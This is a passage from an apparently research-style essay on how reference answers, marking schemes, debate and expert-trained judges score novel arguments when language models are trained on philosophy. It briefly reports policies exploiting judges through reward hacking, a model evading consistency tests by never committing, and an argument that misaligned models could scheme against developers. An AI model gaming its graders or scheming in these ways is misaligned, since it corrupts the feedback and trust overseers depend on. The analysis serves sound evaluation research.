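| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
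| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Models that skipped the first two stages and were trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) cites an older study that found the opposite pattern, in which imitation preserved variety and reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced it. The training data probably explains some of the difference, as Karouzos and colleagues argue.

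The reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 used automatic checks of correctness, so these figures don't show what effect a judge with a reference would have. But they raise a question about the method of Shi and colleagues, which first trained the model to imitate the references. If imitating a single source has a similar effect there, the model may lose most of its unusual arguments before the judge scores anything, and a better judge wouldn't bring them back.

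Some of the lost variety is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this effect by measuring variety only among correct answers. On IFEval, 83% of the decline remained, but on one programming benchmark only 38% did. The equivalent for arguments would be to measure variety only among sound ones.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's methods when no judge is involved. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a model that could solve database problems in five styles. After GRPO with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, it used one style for most of its answers. A different form of the penalty preserved much more of the variety. So if a philosophy model stopped writing the friend argument after training, the reference answer wouldn't necessarily be the cause.

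Researchers could find out by training two copies of a model on the same philosophical questions with the same judge, giving the judge reference answers for only one copy. They would then sample essays from each copy, have experts group them by main argument, and count the distinct sound arguments in each set. The samples would have to be large, because an argument that appears in 1% of essays has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of about 300, but only a 15% chance in a sample of 16.

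## Which ways of using references reduce the penalty?

A developer who wants to keep the reference can change how the judge uses it. The judge can treat the reference as advice, compare each answer with several references, compare each answer with a corrected version of that answer, or use the reference only to accept answers and check the rest independently. Any of these designs could in principle give the friend argument a fair score. But most published tests measure overall accuracy, and a judge can become more accurate overall while rejecting more of the sound arguments that its reference omits.

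### References as advice

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) includes a grading prompt with both a reference solution and a marking scheme, but the prompt describes the scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script". Under the prompt's rules, mathematical validity takes precedence over both. If a proof uses another valid method, the judge should match its steps to the checkpoints that serve the same purpose, and shouldn't deduct points for omitting a step the method doesn't need.

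On the invented rubric for the experience machine, the friend essay scored 0.49 because it didn't mention people's refusal to plug in. A judge following the advisory policy would credit it for using the machine to show that something besides experience matters. The objection about attachment to one's present life doesn't apply to the friend argument, so the judge could also leave that criterion's 0.7 out of the total. The score would then be

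(1.0 + 1.0 + 0.9) / (3.9 − 0.7) = 0.91

The recital of the standard argument, which leaves out the central step, would stay at 0.74.

This works only if the judge understands what each criterion is for. Suppose a bad essay rejects hedonism because the machine might break down. A hedonist would worry about that too, since a breakdown would spoil the experience. But the essay uses the machine to argue against hedonism, so a lenient judge might give it the same credit as the friend essay.

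In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version of the prompt while choosing a judge to train a small model to write proofs. For each of 438 human-graded proofs of 22 competition problems, they calculated how far the judge's score was from the judge's average for that problem, did the same with the human scores, and counted the difference between the two results as the judge's error. A judge that is equally harsh on every proof therefore has no error by this measure, which suits GRPO. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the average error was 1.43 points with the ordinary prompt and 1.21 with the strict one, the lowest of the five prompts tested.

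As printed, the strict prompt requires the judge to follow the scheme and to penalise omitted steps automatically. But it keeps the instruction to credit equivalent steps, so it doesn't rule out other methods entirely.

The lower error is also weak evidence about valid proofs that take an unusual route, because there may have been few of them. If they made up 5% of the proofs and the strict prompt's error on each were 2 points larger, its average error would rise by only 0.1, less than half its lead. In the ProofGrader study, strict wording didn't help every judge.

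Qu and colleagues trained their model with the strict prompt. An expert who read its proofs noticed that they tended strongly towards heavy computation in geometry, where official solutions often take a different approach. So the strict judge didn't eliminate every departure from the official solutions. That may have been impossible in some cases, because training can't favour another kind of proof if all 16 attempts at a problem rely on computation.

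In a separate test, adding a reference solution to the strict prompt increased the error slightly, by 0.02 to 0.08 points. The test treated Gemini 3 Pro's scores as correct, so it couldn't detect any bias that Gemini shared with the judges. Qu and colleagues left out the reference solution and kept the marking scheme.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues provide more direct evidence on false rejections. They had judges label 429 proofs from the ProofGrader study as correct or incorrect, counting a proof as valid if experts had given it at least 6 of 7 points. They report recall, the share of valid proofs that the judge accepted, and precision, the share of accepted proofs that were valid. Their accuracy figures imply that about 22% of the proofs were valid, so

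false rejection rate = 1 − recall

false acceptance rate = recall × (0.22 / 0.78) × (1 − precision) / precision

Adding a marking scheme to one prompt made Qwen3-30B a more accurate judge overall. The share of flawed proofs it accepted fell from about 40% to 15%, but the share of valid proofs it rejected rose from 9% to 15%. For the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, false acceptances fell from about 8% to 6%, and false rejections barely changed, from 21% to 20%. The study doesn't separate valid proofs by route, so it's unclear whether the extra rejections fell on the unusual ones.

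### Several references

With several references, the judge can score an answer by its best match:

score = max(m₁, m₂, …, mₖ)

Here m₁ is the answer's score against reference 1, and so on. An answer then loses nothing for differing from the other references.

Suppose a developer adds two more essays on the experience machine, one that answers the attachment objection at length and another that discusses surveys about plugging in. Both still argue from people's refusal to plug in, so the friend essay's best score might stay at 0.49. Now suppose the developer adds an essay about two people whose lives feel exactly alike, except that one has real friends and the other's friends are only pretending. This essay contains the main idea of the friend argument, so the best score could rise to 0.90.

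Using several references therefore helps a new argument only if one of them contains its idea. If each reference had an independent 5% chance of containing the friend argument, five references would include it 23% of the time, and the developer would need 45 for a 90% chance. References written by a single model would probably do worse, because many would repeat the same argument. A larger set also gives bad essays more chances to match a reference by mistake. If an unsound essay had a 2% chance of mistakenly matching each reference, it would have a 60% chance of matching at least one of the 45.

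*REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that uses several solutions to each olympiad problem, collected from an online forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro first groups solutions that have the same main ideas in the same order. It then finds the group closest to the proof being graded, breaks a solution from that group into steps, divides seven points among the steps and grades the proof.

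The researchers tested the workflow on 90 proofs of problems shortlisted for the IMO and on proofs from MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics. The table shows the average error in points. The first row is for a grader that gives every proof the average score.

| Grader | IMO shortlist | MathArena |
|---|---|---|
| Same average score for every proof | 1.68 | 1.87 |
| No reference | 1.76 | 2.32 |
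| Closest reference, no marking scheme | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| Closest reference and marking scheme | 1.26 | 1.49 |
| Scheme with more points for ideas that are harder to find | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| Scheme with points for intermediate results | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| Scheme combining both | 1.36 | 1.50 |

Most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. Averaging several runs of the grader without a reference gave no consistent gain, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the researchers didn't include a grader with one fixed reference, so the results can't show how much having several references helped.

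The results also contain little evidence about false rejections. On the IMO shortlist, even the grader without a reference gave complete proofs 6 or 7 points. The workflow mainly made the scores of incomplete proofs more accurate, since the simpler grader had often overrated them.

A proof unlike any of the references could still do badly. The matching prompt has the model compare the proof's main ideas with each group's, counting how many agree from the start and then how many appear in the same order. The model must choose a group, and it takes the first one listed if there is a tie. A proof that shares no ideas with any reference would therefore get a marking scheme based on whichever solution was listed first.

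The grading prompt allows alternative routes, but an incomplete alternative step earns nothing, "even if the core insight is correct". A student who completes only part of an expected step can still earn some of its points. Hardly any argument in philosophy is complete, so a rule like this could penalise most new ideas there.

An alternative step also can't contradict key facts in the reference, which the prompt describes as guaranteed to be correct. That is reasonable if the reference is a valid proof, although the grouping prompt keeps forum posts that may be incorrect. But a philosophical reference could easily contain a disputed premise. If it claimed that our intuitions about simulated friends are unreliable, the friend essay would lose points for contradicting it, even though that premise is what the two sides disagree about.

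Marking schemes based on several references can also be too narrow. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper about MathArena, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote schemes for the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, using several reference solutions for each. Some schemes excluded even minor variations of valid approaches, and the researchers had to revise most of the schemes by hand. They found that small wording problems often misled the judges.

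The researchers then had three models grade each proof. If the scores were within two points, the lowest counted. (They had intended a limit of one point, but a bug widened it.) Otherwise, each judge read all three evaluations and scored the proof again, and the lowest new score counted. The panel gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 46.4% of the available points, compared with 47.0% after human review. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone gave them 66.1%, but GPT-5.4 alone gave them 47.0%, so a good single judge did as well as the panel here. The human reviewers had read the judges' explanations, so their scores weren't an independent check.

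Taking the lowest score guards against generous judges but may penalize unusual proofs. If each judge independently had a 10% chance of wrongly marking down such a proof, the chance that at least one did so would be 27%. Discussion might correct some of these mistakes, but only when the scores were more than two points apart.

### A revised answer as the reference

RevisEval, a method from 2024, has a language model revise each answer and uses the revised version as the reference. For the friend essay, a good revision would keep the friend argument and repair any weak steps. The essay would then lose points for its own mistakes, but not for leaving out people's refusal to plug in.

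The result depends heavily on what the revising model changes. If it treats the standard argument as essential, it may rewrite the friend essay around people's refusal, and the judge will again be comparing the friend argument with the standard one. If it leaves a fatal flaw in place, the flawed essay will match its revision almost perfectly. The number of changes is also a poor guide to quality. A clumsy but sound 500-word essay might need 60 words changed, while an unsound one might need only a "not" added to reverse a premise.

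This method would probably work best on questions the revising model already understands. In experiments by Krumdick and colleagues, a judge's own solution helped it only on questions it could answer. Revising an answer may be easier than writing a solution from scratch, as those judges did, because the answer supplies the idea. But the model still has to understand why a new argument works in order to repair it.

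To test whether a revising model keeps new arguments, researchers could give it sound essays with unusual arguments, along with copies that contain a planted error. They would count how often the model kept the main argument and how often it fixed the error. Better overall agreement with human raters wouldn't show whether the model keeps such arguments.

### Accept a match and check the rest

A two-stage judge accepts answers that match the reference and sends all others to an independent check. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* used a similar grader with a factual note, but it judged short factual answers, for which the note could supply independent evidence. For the friend argument, the checker would have to assess the reasoning.

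If m is the probability that a sound argument passes the match, and f is the probability that the checker rejects a sound argument, then

false rejection rate = (1 − m) × f

When the reference contains only the standard argument, m should be close to 0 for the friend argument, so its chance of rejection is about f. A perfect checker would remove the penalty, while one that rejected every unfamiliar argument would leave it unchanged.

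Bad arguments also get two chances to pass. If an unsound essay passes the match with probability g and the independent check with probability h, then

false acceptance rate = g + (1 − g) × h

The earlier comparison of judges with and without a reference used invented error rates for three policies. The table adds a two-stage judge that uses the judge with a reference for matching and the one without for checking. If their mistakes are independent, the two-stage judge would wrongly reject 0.5% of sound standard essays and 15% of sound novel ones, and wrongly accept 46% of unsound ones.

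| Policy (1,000 essays) | Errors with a reference | Errors without a reference | Errors with two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 107 | 316 | 329 |
| Strong but conventional | 82 | 166 | 102 |
| Strong and varied | 280 | 220 | 154 |

The two-stage judge does best with the varied policy, which writes many sound novel essays. It does worst with the weak policy, because most of that policy's essays are unsound and the checker accepts too many of them.

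A stricter checker would accept fewer bad essays but also reject more good ones. The proof study by Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues shows how large this trade-off can be. None of the checkers in the table below had a reference. The balanced instructions allow small mistakes, while the strict ones require a rigorous justification of every step. The rates come from the same 429 proofs and formulas as before.

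| Checker | Valid proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, balanced instructions | 9% | 40% |
| Qwen3-30B, strict instructions | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, balanced instructions | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, each step checked separately | 64% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, strict instructions | 74% | under 1% |

If the checker were GPT-OSS-120B with strict instructions, it would still reject about three in four valid proofs that didn't match the reference. The balanced version of the same model would be a much better choice. These rates cover all valid proofs, and a checker might do worse on the unusual ones that a two-stage judge would send it.

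Even a strong checker can accept a bad argument. In the same study, GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems, all with critical errors, and accepted 7. Neither giving it a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgments fixed this.

One of the seven proofs was meant to show that a certain sum is always divisible by n + 1. It represented the tables counted by the sum as coloured polygons with n + 1 corners, one of them marked, and used rotation to show that the number of polygons is divisible by n + 1. It then relied on the false claim that there are as many polygons as tables. The marked corner can be in any of n + 1 positions, so each table corresponds to n + 1 polygons, and the number of polygons is divisible by n + 1 whether or not the sum is. GPT-5 called the construction clean and noted that the conclusion matched the correct answer.

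In training, the scores from the two stages also have to be on the same scale. Suppose fifteen essays match the reference and get 0.80, while the friend essay gets 0.75 because the checker scores everything slightly lower. Since the other essays tie, GRPO would penalize the friend essay heavily. To prevent this, developers could send some of the matching essays to the checker too, measure the average difference between the two scores, and correct for it.

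### The cost in judge calls

The table shows how many model calls each design might need to grade 16 answers to one question. The RefGrader estimate is for a question whose reference solutions fall into three groups. The estimate for the two-stage judge is for a case where four answers don't match the reference and the checker judges each of them five times.

| Design | Calls made once per question | Calls for the 16 answers | Total |
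|---|---|---|---|
| One advisory reference | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| RefGrader | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Revised answer as the reference | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Two stages | 0 | 36 | 36 |

RefGrader can reuse its groups, solution analyses and marking schemes, so each new answer needs only a matching call and a grading call. The MathArena panel uses one call to standardise each proof's format, three to grade it and up to three more if the judges disagree, so it would need 64 to 112 calls for 16 answers.

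These differences add up quickly in training. Qu and colleagues graded 1,024 proofs in each batch, and chose GPT-OSS-20B partly because it was faster and cheaper than the larger judge they had considered. A two-stage judge saves the most calls when most answers match the reference. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found little further gain in choosing among proofs beyond 32 judgments per proof. Even if each of the four unmatched answers got 32 judgments, the total would be 144 calls, compared with 512 if every answer did.

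## Can a judge rate the argument itself instead of comparing it with an answer?

The second stage of a two-stage judge has to assess an unfamiliar argument without a reference. If it decided whether hedonism is false, its verdict on the friend argument would depend on its side in a debate philosophers haven't settled. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have tried a narrower task, in which the judge reads a text defending a position and one argument against it, then rates how much damage the argument does. People who disagree about the position can often agree on this rating.

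### Rating the damage to a position

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report 2,140 expert ratings of arguments in their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). The dataset contains 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects that include philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, which describes an earlier, smaller release, gives the full rubric.

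Raters score each argument on seven scales from 0 to 1, including centrality and strength. Centrality is how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the argument refutes those claims. Suppose a text says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. If X is false, the probability of Z falls by a third, to 50%, so an argument against X has a centrality of about one third.

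Multiplying centrality by strength gives the total damage. For someone who starts out fully convinced of the position,

confidence after the argument = 1 − centrality × strength

The friend argument attacks the main claim of hedonism, so its centrality is 1. If a rater gives it a strength of 0.5, it should leave a convinced hedonist about 50% confident in that claim.

The other scales cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, whether the argument sticks to a single issue, and overall quality. For the overall score, raters start from centrality times strength and adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

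The rubric gives an argument no credit for being well known. An appeal to authority adds no strength, so "most philosophers reject hedonism" would score 0. Raters who already know an objection have to consider its effect on someone who doesn't. An objection loses points if anyone who held the position would obviously have thought of it already, so a very familiar argument may score lower than a new one. Insight and good writing can raise a middling overall score from about 0.5 to 0.6.

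The format suits objections, such as the friend argument against hedonism, better than other kinds of philosophy. A new theory of well-being may not argue against any single position, so a judge would need another way to rate how much it explains.

### How closely experts agree

Emery Cooper, one of the researchers, rated nearly all of the arguments. To check her ratings against other people's, the team used a weighted difference:

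difference = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the gap between two raters' scores on that item, and "dead weight" means irrelevant material. If Cooper gave an argument a clarity score below 0.5, only the gaps in clarity and overall quality count, each with a weight of one half. The table compares Cooper's first ratings with those of three colleagues and GPT-5, the best model tested on the earlier release.

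| Colleague | Arguments rated by both | Colleague's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alex Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

These four people rated a further test set of 52 arguments, and two others rated part of it. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their ratings, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. The raters' initial scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final scores by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's scores differed from that average by 0.169.

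In one case, raters who held opposite views on an argument's conclusion largely agreed on how strong the argument was. The method depends on this kind of agreement, but a single case is weak evidence for it. Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail in a refutation.

One of the three large disagreements that remained after the discussion is closer to the experience machine. The position is that only other people's interference can make someone unfree. The argument against it is that a person born without legs and one whose government removed their legs at birth are in the same condition, so it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave this argument 0.35 overall, while the other three gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

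The friend argument also relies on readers' intuitions about a pair of cases. Under the rubric, raters should judge such claims by combining their own intuitions with a guess about most people's. A hedonist might therefore give the argument some credit, but probably less than other raters would.

### The latest scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because expert ratings vary.

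LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, and 20% from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The estimated ceiling for the whole index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, at 73.6 (plus or minus 2.1). To reach that total, it would have needed at least 56 on LMCA, even with perfect scores on the other two tests. Cooper and colleagues say that the best LMCA scores are still well below 85, but they loosely expect models to start reaching the ceiling in about a year. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

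A judge could get a high LMCA score and still penalize unfamiliar arguments. Suppose the experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, and a judge whose errors are random scores 80. If one argument in ten were unfamiliar and the judge lowered its ratings of those by 0.2, its score would fall only to about 79.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* does not report a judge's accuracy on unfamiliar arguments separately. Researchers could measure this by asking philosophers to label each argument as familiar or unfamiliar, then checking whether a judge rates the unfamiliar ones lower than the experts do. If a tenth of the 1,461 arguments were unfamiliar and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, its average error on the unfamiliar arguments could be estimated to within about 0.03.

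### Do rated examples become references?

Cooper and colleagues also use LMCA to grade arguments that aren't in the dataset. One model writes a new argument against a position text. A second model then rates it, given the rubric and the existing arguments against that text with their expert ratings. The researchers call the results "fairly accurate" but give no figures.

Unlike a reference answer, these examples usually include weak arguments as well as good ones, and the judge doesn't have to match the new argument to any of them. But they are still arguments about the same position, so the judge could copy the rating of whichever one the new argument resembles.

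An argument that resembles none of them might drift towards their average. As a simple model, suppose that

rating = w × judge's own assessment + (1 − w) × average rating of the examples

Suppose the examples are the standard argument against hedonism, rated 0.60, a survey about plugging in, rated 0.40, and a complaint about electricity bills, rated 0.05. Their average is 0.35. If the judge gives its own rating a weight of w = 0.6 and the average the remaining 0.4, a friend argument it would rate 0.70 gets 0.56, and an unsound new argument it would rate 0.10 gets 0.20. The averaging lowers the scores of sound new arguments and raises those of unsound ones, while a restatement of the standard argument can take that example's 0.60.

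Researchers could use LMCA to test whether this happens. For a position with at least four rated arguments, they could set one aside, have the judge rate it using the others as examples, and compare the result with the experts' rating. They could then repeat the test with examples from a different position. These examples would still show the judge how experts use the scale, but an argument about voting systems could hardly serve as a reference for one about hedonism. If the judge's accuracy didn't drop, a developer could use the unrelated examples and avoid the risk.

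### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes a judge trained directly on the ratings. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B and asked it to rate each argument with a single digit from 0 to 9. They calculated the rating from the digits' probabilities, as Girrbach and colleagues had done. The judge writes no reasoning first, so each rating takes one step, and the same argument always gets the same rating.

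For training, they spread the target over nearby digits:

target for digit d ∝ exp(−(d − e)² / 2s²)

Here e is the expert's rating on the same scale and s sets the width of the spread. A prediction one digit from the expert's rating therefore receives a much smaller penalty than one five digits away. This also stops the model from approximating a middle rating by splitting its probability between the two ends of the scale.

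The researchers measured how well the judge ranked arguments against the same position. If the expert rated two arguments 0.7 and 0.4, the judge's error is 0.3 for reversing their order, 0.15 for rating them equally and 0 for ordering them correctly. On the earlier release of LMCA, random ratings had an average error of 0.173.

Training reduced the judge's error on held-out arguments in all five splits and closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the researchers also trained for longer, using only 262 rated arguments, and tested the judge on Mandarin translations.

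| Test set | Before training | After 3 passes through the data | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Most of the improvement came from very poor arguments. One test split had 58 model-written arguments that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original model gave them an average of 0.72 and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or more, which is consistent with the high scores other judges give without references. After training, it scored none of them that high. For 42 equally poor arguments by humans, the share scored at 0.9 or more fell from 10% to 0%.

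With a sample of 58, the true rate after training could still be as high as about 5%. The drop might also mean that the trained judge gives fewer scores above 0.9 to all arguments, including good ones. The ranking error doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on order, and it fell too. The poor arguments were also somewhat more likely to fool a judge than a typical batch, because the team had used judge models to filter model-written arguments before adding them to LMCA.

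The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the arguments, so it hadn't just memorised phrases. But this doesn't test for a novelty penalty, because the arguments themselves stayed the same. That test would need different arguments in the same style. For instance, researchers could remove from the training data every argument that compares two cases, as the friend argument does, and then check whether the trained judge underrates good arguments of that kind.

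Skipping the reasoning may matter more for unfamiliar arguments, which the judge has to work out because it can't recognise them. Overall, writing out its reasoning helped the original Qwen model only slightly, reducing its error from 0.108 to 0.100. It reduced Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050. Results for older models were mixed in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, where extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112.

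The researchers had not yet trained a policy against this judge. They expected reward hacking to be a major challenge, which is reasonable because policies have learned to exploit judges that agreed closely with a trusted standard. Arguments that a policy has optimised to score well with the judge would be a much harder test than the ones in LMCA.

### What consistency tests can catch

A judge can also check whether a model's claims fit together. ACCoRD collects related probabilities or preferences from separate copies of a model and checks them against a logical rule. For example, A can't be less likely than A and B both being true. The dataset has almost 14,000 such tests of 18 types. Models wrote all of them, and the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved themselves.

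A similar test works on an argument that nobody has seen before. If two premises together imply a conclusion, then

P(conclusion) ≥ P(premise 1) + P(premise 2) − 1

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to the claim that the programme with the real friend is better for the woman, and 99% to the claim that hedonism implies the two are equally good for her. It then has to assign at least 79% to hedonism being false. If it assigns only 50%, its probabilities are inconsistent and at least one of them has to change. A judge can check this without a reference answer.

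The test doesn't identify which number is wrong. The model might assign too high a probability to the claim about the friend or to hedonism. The test also can't detect a false premise to which the model consistently assigns a high probability. A judge that gave every unfamiliar premise a low probability would pass and still penalize novel arguments as much as before.

Rewarding consistency could also teach a model to say as little as possible. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that a model can pass a test for contradictory answers by never saying whether a conclusion follows. A model trained only on such a test might stop making bold arguments, including good ones.

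Some mistakes come from a shift in the meaning of a word, which probabilities may not reveal. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model applies a concept the same way when evaluating as it did when generating an answer. A hedonist might object that the friend argument uses "better" to describe a more admirable life in one place and a life that benefits the woman in another. Asking the model to apply the word to a few other lives could expose this shift. Its answers would be evidence about the argument's reasoning, whether or not the argument resembled a published one.

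### What a debate can catch

In a debate, one model attacks an argument and another defends it, so the judge sees specific objections and replies. This could help a novel argument a lot. If a judge marked the friend essay down for ignoring people's attachment to their present lives, the defender could explain why that objection doesn't apply. The attacker could also point out any flaws in the essay's reasoning.

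*Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, describes an automated version. Their algorithm, ArgRank, scores the parties to a debate, and they trained a model, DebateGPT, to raise its score by debating itself. They draw partly on a tradition in which an argument is valid if no opponent has a strategy that defeats it. In practice, they measure how much computation it takes to defeat an argument.

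That standard needs no canonical source. But ArgRank takes its idea of a statement's authority from the study of networks, where a node gains importance from its links to others. An unusual premise with little support from the rest of the debate might therefore start with a low score even though nobody has refuted it. Bricman and colleagues also draw on coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, which would raise the same concern.

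Invalid objections are another risk. Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model invent counterexamples to a definition and another copy repair the definition, repeatedly, for 20 concepts. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid. If an attacker raises ten invalid objections to a sound argument, and each has an independent 5% chance of convincing the judge, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A defender's replies can lower that chance, but the defender may have fewer ready for a new argument than for a standard one.

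Debates can also fail when an argument is so long or tangled that the attacker suspects a mistake but can't locate it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* considers this problem of obfuscated arguments at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, and includes the clarity scale partly to address it. In that rubric, an argument is clear if a careful reader can eventually work out what it claims, so a dense but precise argument can still get a 1.

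### Carlsmith's case for human-like philosophy

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives a reason to care about how models learn to rate arguments. He argues that advanced AI systems will constantly have to decide how concepts that work in ordinary cases apply to strange ones, as philosophers often do. For example, an AI trying to avoid manipulating people may have ways of influencing them that no human has ever had, and may be unable to explain its options to them without influencing how they respond.

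He therefore wants AI systems to be both able and disposed to do philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He expects models to become able to do it eventually as they improve, so he worries more about whether they will be disposed to. He calls the goal "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy because some questions, especially in ethics, may have no answer independent of human ways of thinking.

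Training a judge to rate arguments is hard because feedback is scarce. A forecaster can practise on older or shorter-term questions, but an ethicist never gets a result to check a judgment against. Philosophers sometimes reach a consensus, but Carlsmith points out that it could be wrong. An encyclopedia entry could be wrong too, just as an answer key could.

He proposes training on excellent human examples, preferably cases where someone has to apply a concept to a live problem. He considers most academic papers less useful for this. He also wants the best human judges to do the evaluation, because people can often recognise good reasoning they couldn't have produced. An expert who would never have thought of the friend argument may still see its force. To go beyond human ability, he suggests having AI help people evaluate, and using tools that examine how a model reached its answer.

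Experts' first reactions may be the wrong target, though, if the goal is to match what people would endorse on reflection. In the LMCA test set, Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, and her ratings after a second look differed by 0.077. She had model judgments available for the second look but felt that they helped little compared with checking again. Training a judge only on first ratings could teach it to reject arguments that its own raters would later accept.

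Some people would rather not improve models' conceptual reasoning. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is much of what stops them from scheming against their developers. Supporters of the research expect it to speed up safety work more than scheming. This dispute is about whether to train the skill, so it applies equally to judges with and without a reference answer.

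### Whose taste does the judge learn?

A judge trained on expert ratings learns the experts' tastes along with their skill. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in LMCA, and four of the six people in the rating test helped write the index. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses 747 arguments from the dataset to test other models and compares each model's ratings with one person's. If that person finds an unusual intuition unconvincing, a judge that agrees with the intuition will look wrong.

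Carlsmith accepts that different people might endorse different kinds of philosophy. He compares choosing whose version to use with choosing whose values an AI should follow, and takes no side on either. He wants to preserve the human way of thinking, which weakens the objection a little because that way of thinking is part of what human raters contribute. But an argument's validity isn't a matter of taste, and a rater who fails to notice that a reply doesn't address the argument it targets has made an error.

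More varied raters would help. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertisement invites experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law to spend four months at the company, partly to design tests and training environments in their fields. They would bring a wider range of views than one rater, but the company would still choose who to hire.

Developers could also preserve raters' disagreement in the training data. A judge trained only on Cooper's ratings would learn to give the argument about the two people without legs 0.35, and one trained on the average of all four raters would give it 0.63. A judge trained on the full spread of ratings could predict that good philosophers would disagree about such arguments, and a trainer could then send those arguments to more raters instead of penalising the policy for writing them.
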